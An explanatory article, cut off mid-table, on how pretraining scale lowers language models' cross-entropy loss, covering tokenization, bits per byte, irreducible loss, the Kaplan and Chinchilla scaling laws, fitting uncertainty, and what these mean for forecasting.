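# Exponential Inputs, Linear Gains: How Training Scale Lowers Cross-Entropy Loss and What That Means for AI Forecasting

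## What cross-entropy loss measures and what goes into training

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The standard measure of those predictions is cross-entropy loss, and a lower loss is better. Researchers have found that loss falls very regularly as training grows. Each tenfold increase in computation, data or model size removes roughly the same fraction of the avoidable error, which over a short range is close to a constant amount. This matters to forecasters because the inputs are fairly easy to project a few years ahead. If loss can be predicted from the inputs, and abilities from loss, then forecasters can use spending plans to predict what future models will be able to do,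 but both assumptions need a good deal of checking.

For years, cross-entropy loss mattered mostly to people who train models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should compare models by loss and base shared safety standards on the comparison. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of drawbacks.

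### Tokens and held-out text

Models work on tokens, which are short chunks of text. Each developer chooses a tokenizer, a fixed procedure that splits text into tokens, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. At every position, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. Training then compares the probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining repeats this process, called next-token prediction, an enormous number of times.

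A model can also score well by memorizing its training text, so the loss that matters is on held-out text, which the developer kept out of training. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they tend to test it on material newer than its knowledge cutoff. Ivanov did this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, testing models that anyone can download on nine collections of text and code.

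### The loss of a four-word sentence

Cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. For a text of T tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all the tokens before it)

The unit is the nat per token; "nat" just signals natural logarithms. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate", which will do here too. Treat each word as one token, let a start marker stand before the first, and invent some probabilities:

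| Token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p (nats) | −log₂ p (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1/8 | 2.079 | 3 |
| really | 1/16 | 2.773 | 4 |
| like | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1 |
| chocolate | 1/16 | 2.773 | 4 |
| Total | 1/4096 (product) | 8.318 | 12 |

Dividing 8.318 by four gives a loss of 2.079 nats per token. The same result has several other names:

- Its exponential, e^2.079 = 8, is the perplexity. A model that hesitated evenly between eight candidates at every step would get the same score.
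- Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to 3 bits per token.
- One over the perplexity, 1/8, is the geometric mean of the four probabilities. (The ordinary average is 0.1875, which is higher because the easy word "like" pulls it up.)

Writers often use perplexity and loss interchangeably. This is harmless in an argument, since each can be calculated from the other, but a reader of charts has to know which one is on the axis. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.7 is a perplexity of about 2. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

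Because the loss is logarithmic, the effect of changing a token's probability depends only on the ratio of the new probability to the old. If a better model doubled the probability of "chocolate" from 1/16 to 1/8, the loss on this sentence would fall by 0.693/4, or 0.173 nats. Doubling the probability of "like" from 1/2 to 1 would lower it by the same amount. A token with probability zero makes the loss infinite. Loss measures the quality of a model's probabilities, which is separate from its usefulness. In Ivanov's counterexample, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but might still be arbitrarily capable.

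The column of bits measures storage space. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that −log₂ p is the smallest number of bits that can store a token so that anyone with the same model can recover it. The sentence above would take 12 bits. A better predictor therefore makes a smaller file, which is why Pachocki can describe pretraining as training a compressor. But the recipient also needs the model, and even the smallest one Greene tested takes up 600 megabytes, far more than any of the texts he compressed with it.

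### Comparing losses across tokenizers and texts

Suppose another developer's tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 1/8 and 1/2. Their product is still 1/16, so the model predicts the sentence exactly as well as before, and the total is still 12 bits. But those bits are now averaged over five tokens instead of four, so the loss drops from 2.079 to 1.664 nats per token and the perplexity from 8 to about 5.3.

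Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the per-token perplexity of Anthropic's models and makes a naive comparison misleading. A change of tokenizer can also distort comparisons between one company's own models. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

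The remedy is to divide by something that no tokenizer can change. Computers store text as bytes, one per character for plain English, and software documentation hosted on Mintlify gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (loss in nats per token / ln 2) × (tokens / bytes)

"I really like chocolate" is 23 bytes long, including spaces. The four-token version has a loss of 3 bits per token and the five-token version 2.4, so 3 × 4/23 and 2.4 × 5/23 both give 0.52 bits per byte. Some researchers divide by characters instead, an older practice that *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* traces to work on models that predict one character at a time.

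Measuring loss in bits per byte doesn't correct for the choice of test text, which can matter more than the choice of model. Greene ran several sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available Chinese models, on three texts: English news from 2026, a papal encyclical from May 2026, and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. On the news, the model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80 bits per byte and the one with 14 billion needed 0.60. (The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03.) Using a model about 23 times bigger thus lowered the loss by 0.2 bits per byte, while switching from the news to Joyce raised the larger model's loss by 1.27, to 1.87. Although loss values don't carry over from one text to another, the ranking of models can. The models kept the same order on all three texts, and Ivanov likewise found that perplexities on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix correlated strongly.

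### Why the loss has a floor above zero

Part of Joyce's high score comes from the book itself, because no reader, however good, could guess most of its next words. All other writing is also unpredictable, but to a lesser degree.

Suppose people follow "I really like" with "chocolate" 75% of the time and "coffee" 25% of the time. A perfect model gives these words probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, but its average loss is still 0.562 nats because the preceding words don't determine which one a particular writer will pick. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. A model that gives "chocolate" 0.95 and "coffee" 0.05 favors the more likely word but has the highest average loss of the three, 0.787, because its loss is large whenever "coffee" appears.

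The general statement takes only a line of algebra, which *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) sets out. Let P be the true distribution of the text and Q the model's distribution, and average over text drawn from P:

average of ln(1/Q) = average of ln(1/P) + average of ln(P/Q)

The left side is the expected loss. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. In the toy case, the entropy is 0.562 and the even-handed model's divergence is 0.131. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, named the two terms the irreducible loss and the reducible loss. Better training can shrink only the reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability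 and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the irreducible loss as the loss of the best possible predictor.

The floor depends on how much text the predictor can see. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, define a separate minimum for each length of preceding text, and it falls as the length grows. For example, a word that is hard to guess from the previous three words may be obvious from the previous three pages.

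The floor is much harder to establish for real text, because the loss combines entropy and the model's own error in a single number. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can tell from a model's loss on a word how much comes from each, so researchers have to infer the split. Henighan and colleagues fitted curves to the losses of models of many sizes and took the level at which each curve would flatten out as the floor. The method assumes that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would reproduce the true distribution exactly. It worked well for tiny images, where fits against model size and against compute gave floors of 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token. For language, they could get no meaningful estimate, even with data from the largest models of the day.

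A cruder method is to take the lowest loss any model has reached on a text as an upper bound on the text's entropy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gets a bound of about 0.71 bits per byte for its test text this way. The bound applies only to that text, so Greene's larger model getting below 0.71 on the news doesn't contradict it.

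### Parameters, training tokens and compute

Three quantities describe the size of a training run. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of tokens it trains on. C is the compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, which the field counts in FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple approximation connects them:

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about twice as many, adding 4 more. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the context. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those N should count only the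 parameters in use.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten times the compute would allow ten times the parameters, ten times the tokens, or a smaller increase in both, and the resulting loss depends on the choice.

All of this describes pretraining, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, so a company can greatly improve its product without changing that loss.

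Published compute figures may cover both pretraining and post-training. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, according to a discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). That much compute is enough for about 17 runs of the size in the example.

### Reading the axes

Compute varies by factors of thousands and millions, so charts of loss nearly always use logarithmic axes, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. The choice of axes changes the look of a curve completely. Take an invented family of models whose loss starts at 4 nats per token and falls by 10.9% with every tenfold increase in compute:

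| Compute (relative) | Loss (nats per token) | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | |
| 10 | 3.57 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 0.31 |

On a chart with two linear axes, the curve drops steeply and then looks almost flat. The first thousandfold increase in training scale fits into the left-hand tenth of the chart and lowers the loss by 1.17 nats, while the remaining nine tenths show a fall of 0.31 nats. This makes it look as if progress has stopped.

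On a semi-log chart, with compute on a logarithmic axis and loss on an ordinary one, the five points are evenly spaced along the compute axis and form a line that sags slightly. The line would be straight if each tenfold increase in compute removed the same number of nats, but the last column of the table shows that the reductions shrink slightly. The difference is hard to see over only two or three rows.

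With both axes logarithmic, the points do form a straight line, because each loss is the same fraction of the one before. This is a power law with an exponent of −0.05. Adding 1.5 nats of irreducible loss to every row makes the log-log line start to level off, and only subtracting that irreducible loss makes it straight again. Henighan and colleagues subtracted it for images, video and mathematics, but plotted the full loss for language because they had no usable estimate of the irreducible part.

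## The scaling law and the sense in which its gains are linear

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured the exponent of −0.05 in the last table for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained a wide range of small models and looked for a simple rule that connected the models' losses. (Kaplan also wrote Anthropic's reply to Pachocki in 2026.) Two years later, a team at DeepMind fitted a formula that included a floor on the loss. The two formulas have similar slopes over the range that both teams tested, but beyond it their predictions of how long the gains last differ greatly.

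### One formula for each input

Kaplan and his co-authors trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, on about 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. The team then fitted a separate scaling law for each input, with the other inputs plentiful enough not to matter:

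L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

The third formula assumes the best choice of model size for each compute budget. (The original gives compute in petaflop-days, converted here to FLOP.) All three are power laws. Using ten times as many parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, which lowers it by 16%. Using ten times the data lowers it by 20%, and ten times the compute by 11%.

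The exponents matter more than the large constants, which depend on the tokenizer and, as Kaplan and colleagues warn, have no fundamental meaning. The fit for compute held over eight orders of magnitude. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. On books, Wikipedia and other text that the models had not trained on, the loss was somewhat higher but fell with model size at nearly the same rate.

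None of these formulas has a floor, so each predicts a loss of zero for an infinite input. Kaplan and his co-authors knew that this was impossible but saw no flattening in their results. However, their compute-efficient recipe increased the amount of training data so slowly that the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The two predictions crossed at around 10²⁴ FLOP and 1.7 nats per token, though the input estimates could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. They suggested that the loss at this point might be roughly the entropy of the text, and that the trend should level off there or earlier.

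### One formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described all the results with one equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. As the model and dataset grow, both terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E.

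The team mainly studied how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Kaplan's fits implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the model smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule length for all models. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

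DeepMind tested this conclusion at large scale. It had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It then used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted every part of a large collection of test texts better than Gopher did. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 7.16, compared with Gopher's 7.75, a difference of about 0.08 in log-perplexity. Researchers have since called the equation "the Chinchilla law".

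Its published constants were wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart. Then they fitted the same equation again:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
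| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. Rounding β to 0.28 in the paper made the published equation less accurate still. The problem was already visible in that equation, which implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on about 20 and DeepMind's two other methods gave a similar figure. The corrected equation also gives about 20.

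Besiroglu and colleagues estimate standard errors of 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent. These estimates assume that the equation has the right form, which later work has questioned.

### Why a small exponent looks like a straight line

Take the simpler case first, a power law with no floor, and write it as L = A × C^(−a). Its slope on a semi-log chart is the change in loss for a given change in ln C:

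dL / d(ln C) = −a × L

The slope is proportional to the loss, so it isn't constant as it would be on a straight line, but it changes slowly because the exponent is small. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 and a starting loss of 3.00, successive tenfold increases in compute reduce the loss to 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12. The drops are 0.33, 0.29 and 0.26 nats, each about 11% smaller than the one before.

A straight line through the first two points gives a loss of 2.02 at the fourth, which is 0.10 too low. That error is tolerable for a forecast over a thousandfold increase in compute. Over ten tenfold increases, however, the same line gives a loss of −0.26, which is impossible, while the power law gives 0.95.

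The smallness of the exponent does all the work. If a were 0.5, the sequence would run 3.00, 0.95, 0.30, 0.09, and nobody would mistake it for a straight line. The series expansion shows the same thing:

C^(−a) = e^(−a ln C) ≈ 1 − a ln C + ½ (a ln C)²

For a tenfold increase and an exponent of 0.05, the linear term is 0.115 and the quadratic term, which bends the line, is only 0.007. The bend becomes noticeable once *a* ln *C* is no longer small.

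So gains from scale are "linear" in a limited sense. Each multiplication of the input by ten removes the same fraction of the loss, and as long as the loss has not fallen far, the same fraction is nearly the same number of nats. Each of those nearly equal steps still costs ten times as much as the last. (Whether that makes the returns poor is a separate question, which depends on what a nat is worth.)

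### How fast the reducible loss falls

The Chinchilla law has separate exponents for parameters and data, but a forecaster who starts from a compute budget needs a single exponent for compute. It follows from asking what it would take to halve the reducible loss. Halving A/N^α takes 2^(1/α) times the parameters, and halving B/D^β takes 2^(1/β) times the tokens. Compute is about 6ND, so it has to grow by the product of the two, 2^(1/α + 1/β). The reducible loss therefore falls as C^(−r), where

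1/r = 1/α + 1/β, or r = αβ / (α + β)

This argument takes for granted that the cheapest way to halve the sum is to halve both terms. A little calculus confirms it. Substitute D = C/(6N) into the equation, so that only N is left to choose, and set the derivative with respect to N to zero:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

When compute is divided optimally, the ratio of the two terms is constant, so they shrink together. Solving for N and D gives an optimal model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and an optimal dataset size proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are about equal, both exponents are close to one half, which gives the rule that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

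With Hoffmann's constants r is 0.155, and with the replication's it is 0.178. A tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss in the first case and 34% in the second. The table below applies both sets of constants to runs that divide their compute in the best way. (The drops come from unrounded losses.)

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, Hoffmann's constants | Drop | Loss, Besiroglu's constants | Drop |
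|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.92 | | 2.93 | |
| 10²⁰ | 2.55 | 0.37 | 2.55 | 0.37 |
| 10²¹ | 2.30 | 0.26 | 2.31 | 0.25 |
| 10²² | 2.11 | 0.18 | 2.14 | 0.16 |
| 10²³ | 1.99 | 0.13 | 2.03 | 0.11 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 0.09 | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.84 | 0.06 | 1.91 | 0.05 |

The drops in loss now shrink by about a third from row to row, compared with a ninth under Kaplan's law. At 10²², a straight line through the first two losses in Besiroglu's column would already be below the irreducible loss. This is why *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) describes a linear scaling law as an approximation valid only far above the irreducible loss.

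How could Kaplan's team see such a straight line, then? With a floor, the slope against ln C is −r(L − E), a larger exponent acting on a smaller quantity. At 10²⁰ FLOP, Besiroglu's constants put the reducible part at 0.74 nats of a total of 2.55. The slope is 0.178 × 0.74, or 0.131, and dividing by the total loss gives 0.051, almost exactly Kaplan's exponent. At 10²⁴ FLOP the same calculation gives 0.013. The two laws agree closely on the slope near 10²⁰ FLOP, which is in the upper part of the range that Kaplan's team explored, and they separate as compute grows. (The teams used different text and tokenizers, so only the slopes are comparable.)

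Hoffmann's team found a bend in the log-log plot of best loss against compute. They fitted separate straight lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range, and the three lines had different slopes. They left the bend to future work.

### What it costs to halve the loss

Under Kaplan's law, halving the total loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. People often quote this figure to show how hard further progress will be. Under the Chinchilla law, no amount of compute can halve a total loss of 3, because 1.5 is below the floor.

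Halving the reducible loss takes a far smaller increase in compute, to about 88 times the original amount with Hoffmann's constants and about 49 times with the replication's. In the second case, the developer would use 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens.

The factors of a million and 49 can both correctly describe the same range of measurements, because the first is for halving the total loss and the second is for halving the reducible loss. Increasing compute 49-fold from 10²⁰ FLOP lowers the loss on Besiroglu's curve from 2.55 to 2.19. This reduces the total loss by 14% but halves the reducible loss, which is the part a better model could still remove. Any estimate of the compute needed to halve the loss should therefore specify which loss it refers to and, if it is the reducible loss, the value of the floor.

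### How well the measurements fix the curve

The floor is the least certain of these numbers. The two sets of constants describe the same experiments, and in the table above they agree to within about 0.01 nats up to 10²¹ FLOP, where most of the data were. By 10²⁵ FLOP they differ by 0.07 nats. At about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Hoffmann's curve drops below 1.817, the floor under Besiroglu's constants.

Some of Chinchilla's results are sturdier. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts in the original paper differ from those implied by the architectures it lists, by up to 15%. They repeated the fit with three different ways of counting, and the recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter held under all three. When they deliberately multiplied all the counts by a constant, little changed except A.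 Adding or subtracting a constant had a larger effect. As the added amount went from its most negative to its most positive value, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90. This kind of error is realistic because researchers disagree about whether to count a model's embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers. Kaplan's team left them out and Hoffmann's counted them, which explains part of the difference between their exponents.

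A more basic doubt concerns the form of the equation. The Chinchilla law adds up a term for parameters and a term for data, so it implies that extra data is worth the same number of nats to a small model as to a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this at Meta on two large grids of training runs, one of their own and one called Farseer, which another team had published. They found that increasing parameters and data together lowered the loss by more than the two separate effects would suggest. Their remedy is one extra exponent, k, which ties the two terms together:

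L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k to 1 gives back the Chinchilla law. The best fits had k between 0.31 and 0.45, and they changed the other constants a great deal. Compute still divides between parameters and data in the same way, so the exponent for compute is now k × αβ/(α + β), and the published constants give these results:

| Runs | Law | Floor E | Exponent for compute | Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute |
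|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Chinchilla | 0.45 | 0.13 | 25% |
| Farseer | With k | 0.03 | 0.07 | 15% |
| Meta's own | Chinchilla | 1.75 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Meta's own | With k | 1.14 | 0.10 | 21% |

On Farseer, the fitted floor is nearly zero and the exponent falls close to Kaplan's. Videau and colleagues explain that a high floor approached quickly and a low floor approached slowly produce nearly the same bend, and that none of the runs was large enough to tell them apart, so they do not conclude that text has no entropy. On DeepMind's original measurements and a set of runs on code, k was closer to 1, between 0.77 and 0.90, and the extra exponent made little difference to accuracy. The right amount of coupling seems to vary with the data and perhaps with the training recipe.

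This uncertainty is less of a problem for predicting the next few runs than it seems. The Meta team held out the Farseer runs that used the most compute, fitted each law to the runs that used less, and compared the predictions with the held-out losses. The Chinchilla law was off by 2.3% on average and the version with k by 0.6%. A simple power law in compute with a floor, fitted separately for each ratio of tokens to parameters, was off by 1.0%. A developer who always trains at one ratio can therefore predict losses well with a simple curve.

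But because the curve is flat, a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute. Under Kaplan's law, a 1% error in loss means a 22% error in the required compute. Under Besiroglu's version of the Chinchilla law, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 1.7 times the compute at 10²³ FLOP and about 3.5 times at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much predictions can differ between curves that fit the same data about equally well. They took four published sets of runs, including Besiroglu's reconstruction and the runs behind Meta's Llama 3, and fitted the Chinchilla law in the standard way. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute predicted for a given loss varied between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.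 Part of this variation came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure's error, by its own measure, was 2% to 180% higher than that of the best possible fit. But better fitting does not always remove the variation, because on artificial data Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit and still differed by a factor of 75.

Some methods don't estimate the whole curve. DeepMind's second method, probably the most widely used of its three, trains models of various sizes on the same compute, fits a parabola to their losses and takes its minimum as the best size. These parabolas yield the two exponents but not E, A or B, so they can be used to choose a model size but not to forecast the loss. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also finds systematic biases in them.

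A forecaster can reasonably trust an extrapolation one or two tenfold steps beyond a developer's own runs. Predictions five steps out, and estimates of how close today's models are to the loss floor, depend mainly on the choice of equation.

### From compute to calendar time

So far compute has been the horizontal axis. Forecasts need dates, and the usual assumption is that compute grows by a constant factor g every year. The growth cancels the logarithm: ln C then rises by the same amount each year, so a year on the calendar is a fixed distance along the logarithmic axis. With no floor and a small exponent, loss falls almost linearly in time. With a floor, the reducible loss R decays exponentially:

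R(t) = R(0) × g^(−rt)

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year. With Hoffmann's constants, each year's reducible loss is 5^(−0.155), or 0.78, times the previous year's. Starting from 0.30 nats, it falls to 0.23, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.11 over four years, halving about every 2.8 years. The replication's constants give a yearly factor of 0.75 and a halving time of 2.4 years. On Kaplan's law, the total loss falls by 7.7% a year and takes 8.6 years to halve.

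Over one or two years, such a decay is hard to distinguish from a straight line, especially with only a few models to plot. Over longer spans the difference is large. In the example, the loss drops by 0.066 nats in the first year, and a straight line at that rate would reach the floor halfway through the fifth year. The exponential curve still has about a third of its reducible loss left at that point and never reaches the floor.

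Exponential growth in the inputs keeps the decline going. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) calculates how long it would take to lower the loss to 68% of its starting value, assuming an exponent of 0.048, no floor and a fixed supply of electrical power. If the hardware and software never improve, total compute grows only in proportion to time, and the reduction takes about 3,000 times the first year's compute, or about 3,000 years. If efficiency doubles every two years, it takes about 20 years. If efficiency doubles every six months, Lu's formula gives about six years. These times are optimistic if there is a substantial floor. For example, 68% of a starting loss of 2.55 is 1.73, which is below the floor implied by Besiroglu's constants.

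Better algorithms fit into the same scheme. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, assume that research makes every parameter and every token count for a constant percentage more each year. Putting this into the Chinchilla law gives

L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt)

where p and q are the yearly rates at which progress shrinks the two terms. Both reducible terms now decay exponentially even if nobody builds a larger model or collects more text. This is the reasoning behind effective compute, which counts a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of the hardware. Ho and colleagues set E to zero in most versions of their model, because their data could not determine it. They found that this hardly affected their estimates of the speed of progress, but a forecast of the loss itself would be much more sensitive to it.

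### When only one input grows

The compute exponent r applies when parameters and data grow together. If the data stays fixed while the model grows, only the parameter term shrinks, and the loss approaches E + B/D^β instead of E.

With Besiroglu's constants, adding parameters without adding data soon lowers the loss very little. On 300 billion tokens, a model with 10 billion parameters would have a loss of 2.11, one with 100 billion 2.02, and one with a trillion 1.98. An infinitely large model would still have a loss of 1.95. Training the trillion-parameter model would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same compute could train a model with 130 billion parameters on 2.3 trillion tokens, which would reach a slightly lower loss than the infinitely large model trained on 300 billion.

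Developers came close to making this mistake on a large scale, putting most of the growth in compute into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues list four of the largest models of the time, from GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters to Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion, all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

An input that grows too slowly causes a milder form of the same problem. If developers follow Kaplan's advice, they raise the number of tokens by only 1.9 times for every tenfold increase in compute. On Besiroglu's constants, each such step cuts the parameter term by 44% but the data term by only 20%. After several steps, the data term makes up most of the reducible loss, which then falls by about 20% per step, compared with 34% under balanced growth. In general, the term that decays more slowly eventually determines how fast the reducible loss falls.

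When new text runs out, developers can train on the same text several times, but this has limits too. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of different sizes on the same 100 million tokens, with as many passes as helped. A model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.42, and one with 1.4 billion, more than five times as large, reached 3.35. Kaplan's exponent for parameters, which assumes plentiful data, implies a loss of about 3.01 for the larger model. These results depended on strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorization. With the customary weaker penalty, the smaller model reached only 3.88.

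Xu and colleagues then varied the amount of unique text from 100 to 400 million tokens. According to the Chinchilla law, having less text should raise every model's loss by the same number of nats. In their runs the increase was greater for larger models, so the law understated the effect on the largest ones. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards, but the direction agrees with the Meta team's finding, on much larger datasets, that bigger models benefit more from additional data and so are hurt more by a shortage.

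## Why loss falls as a power of the inputs

The fitted curves show how loss falls, but not why it follows a power law or why the exponents for language are so small. An explanation might help forecasters judge whether the law will hold beyond the largest runs so far, and whether a better algorithm could make the curve steeper instead of only shifting it. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each agrees with some of the measurements and conflicts with others.

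### Learning a fixed set of probabilities

Some learning curves need no special theory. Suppose that one of V words always follows "I really like", each with a fixed probability, and that a program estimates these probabilities by counting D examples. The estimate of a probability p has a variance of p(1 − p)/D. When the estimates are close to the truth, the KL divergence is about half the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its p. Each word therefore adds (1 − p)/(2D) on average, and because the probabilities add up to one, the total is

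expected excess loss ≈ (V − 1) / (2D)

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) uses this result as a baseline. With two words and 100 examples, the excess loss is 0.005 nats. With 50,000 words and a million examples, it is 0.025 nats. Ten times as many examples cut the excess by 90%, so it follows a power law with an exponent of 1, and the words' frequencies don't need to have any special distribution.

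Language models learn far more slowly than the baseline. With Besiroglu's data exponent of 0.37, ten times the text removes 57% of the data term in the Chinchilla law. With Kaplan's 0.095, about a tenth of the baseline exponent, it removes 20% of the loss. Much of the difference arises because Kaplan's formula has no floor. The theories predict how the loss above the floor falls, so exponents fitted with a floor test them more fairly, although several of the papers compare their predictions with Kaplan's exponents.

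The exponent of 1 does appear in real networks. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) found that as the amount of training data D grows, with network size fixed, the gap between the network's loss and the lowest loss possible at that size shrinks roughly as 1/D. Exponents are small for whichever input is in short supply. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) finds the same pattern in linear models, where the scarce input's exponent depends on the data and the model, and the other inputs have an exponent of 1.

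The exponent is small when text is the bottleneck because the baseline formula holds only after every outcome has appeared many times in the training data, and with language that never happens. Barkeshli and colleagues counted about 130 million different pairs of adjacent tokens in a large collection of web text, but only 33 million of them appeared more than five times. Longer sequences are rarer still, so however much text a model is trained on, some sequences will hardly have appeared in it.

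### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this long tail of rare things. They assume that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The k-th most useful skill helps with a share of predictions that follows a power law:

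p(k) ∝ k^−(a+1), with a greater than 0

This resembles Zipf's law, the observation that the k-th most common word in a text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k.

Suppose that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. The excess loss of a model with n skills is then proportional to the total frequency of all the skills it lacks, and replacing that sum with an integral gives

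p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ∝ n^−a

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the excess loss falls as N^−a. For data, suppose that a model must see a skill in use some minimum number of times. Then D examples are enough for all skills up to the one for which D × p(n) equals that minimum, so n grows as D^(1/(a+1)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). Here is the calculation for a = 0.4 and a minimum of 100 examples:

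| Skills learned | Predictions that need a missing skill | Frequency of the last skill learned | Examples required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 1 in 78 | 7,800 |
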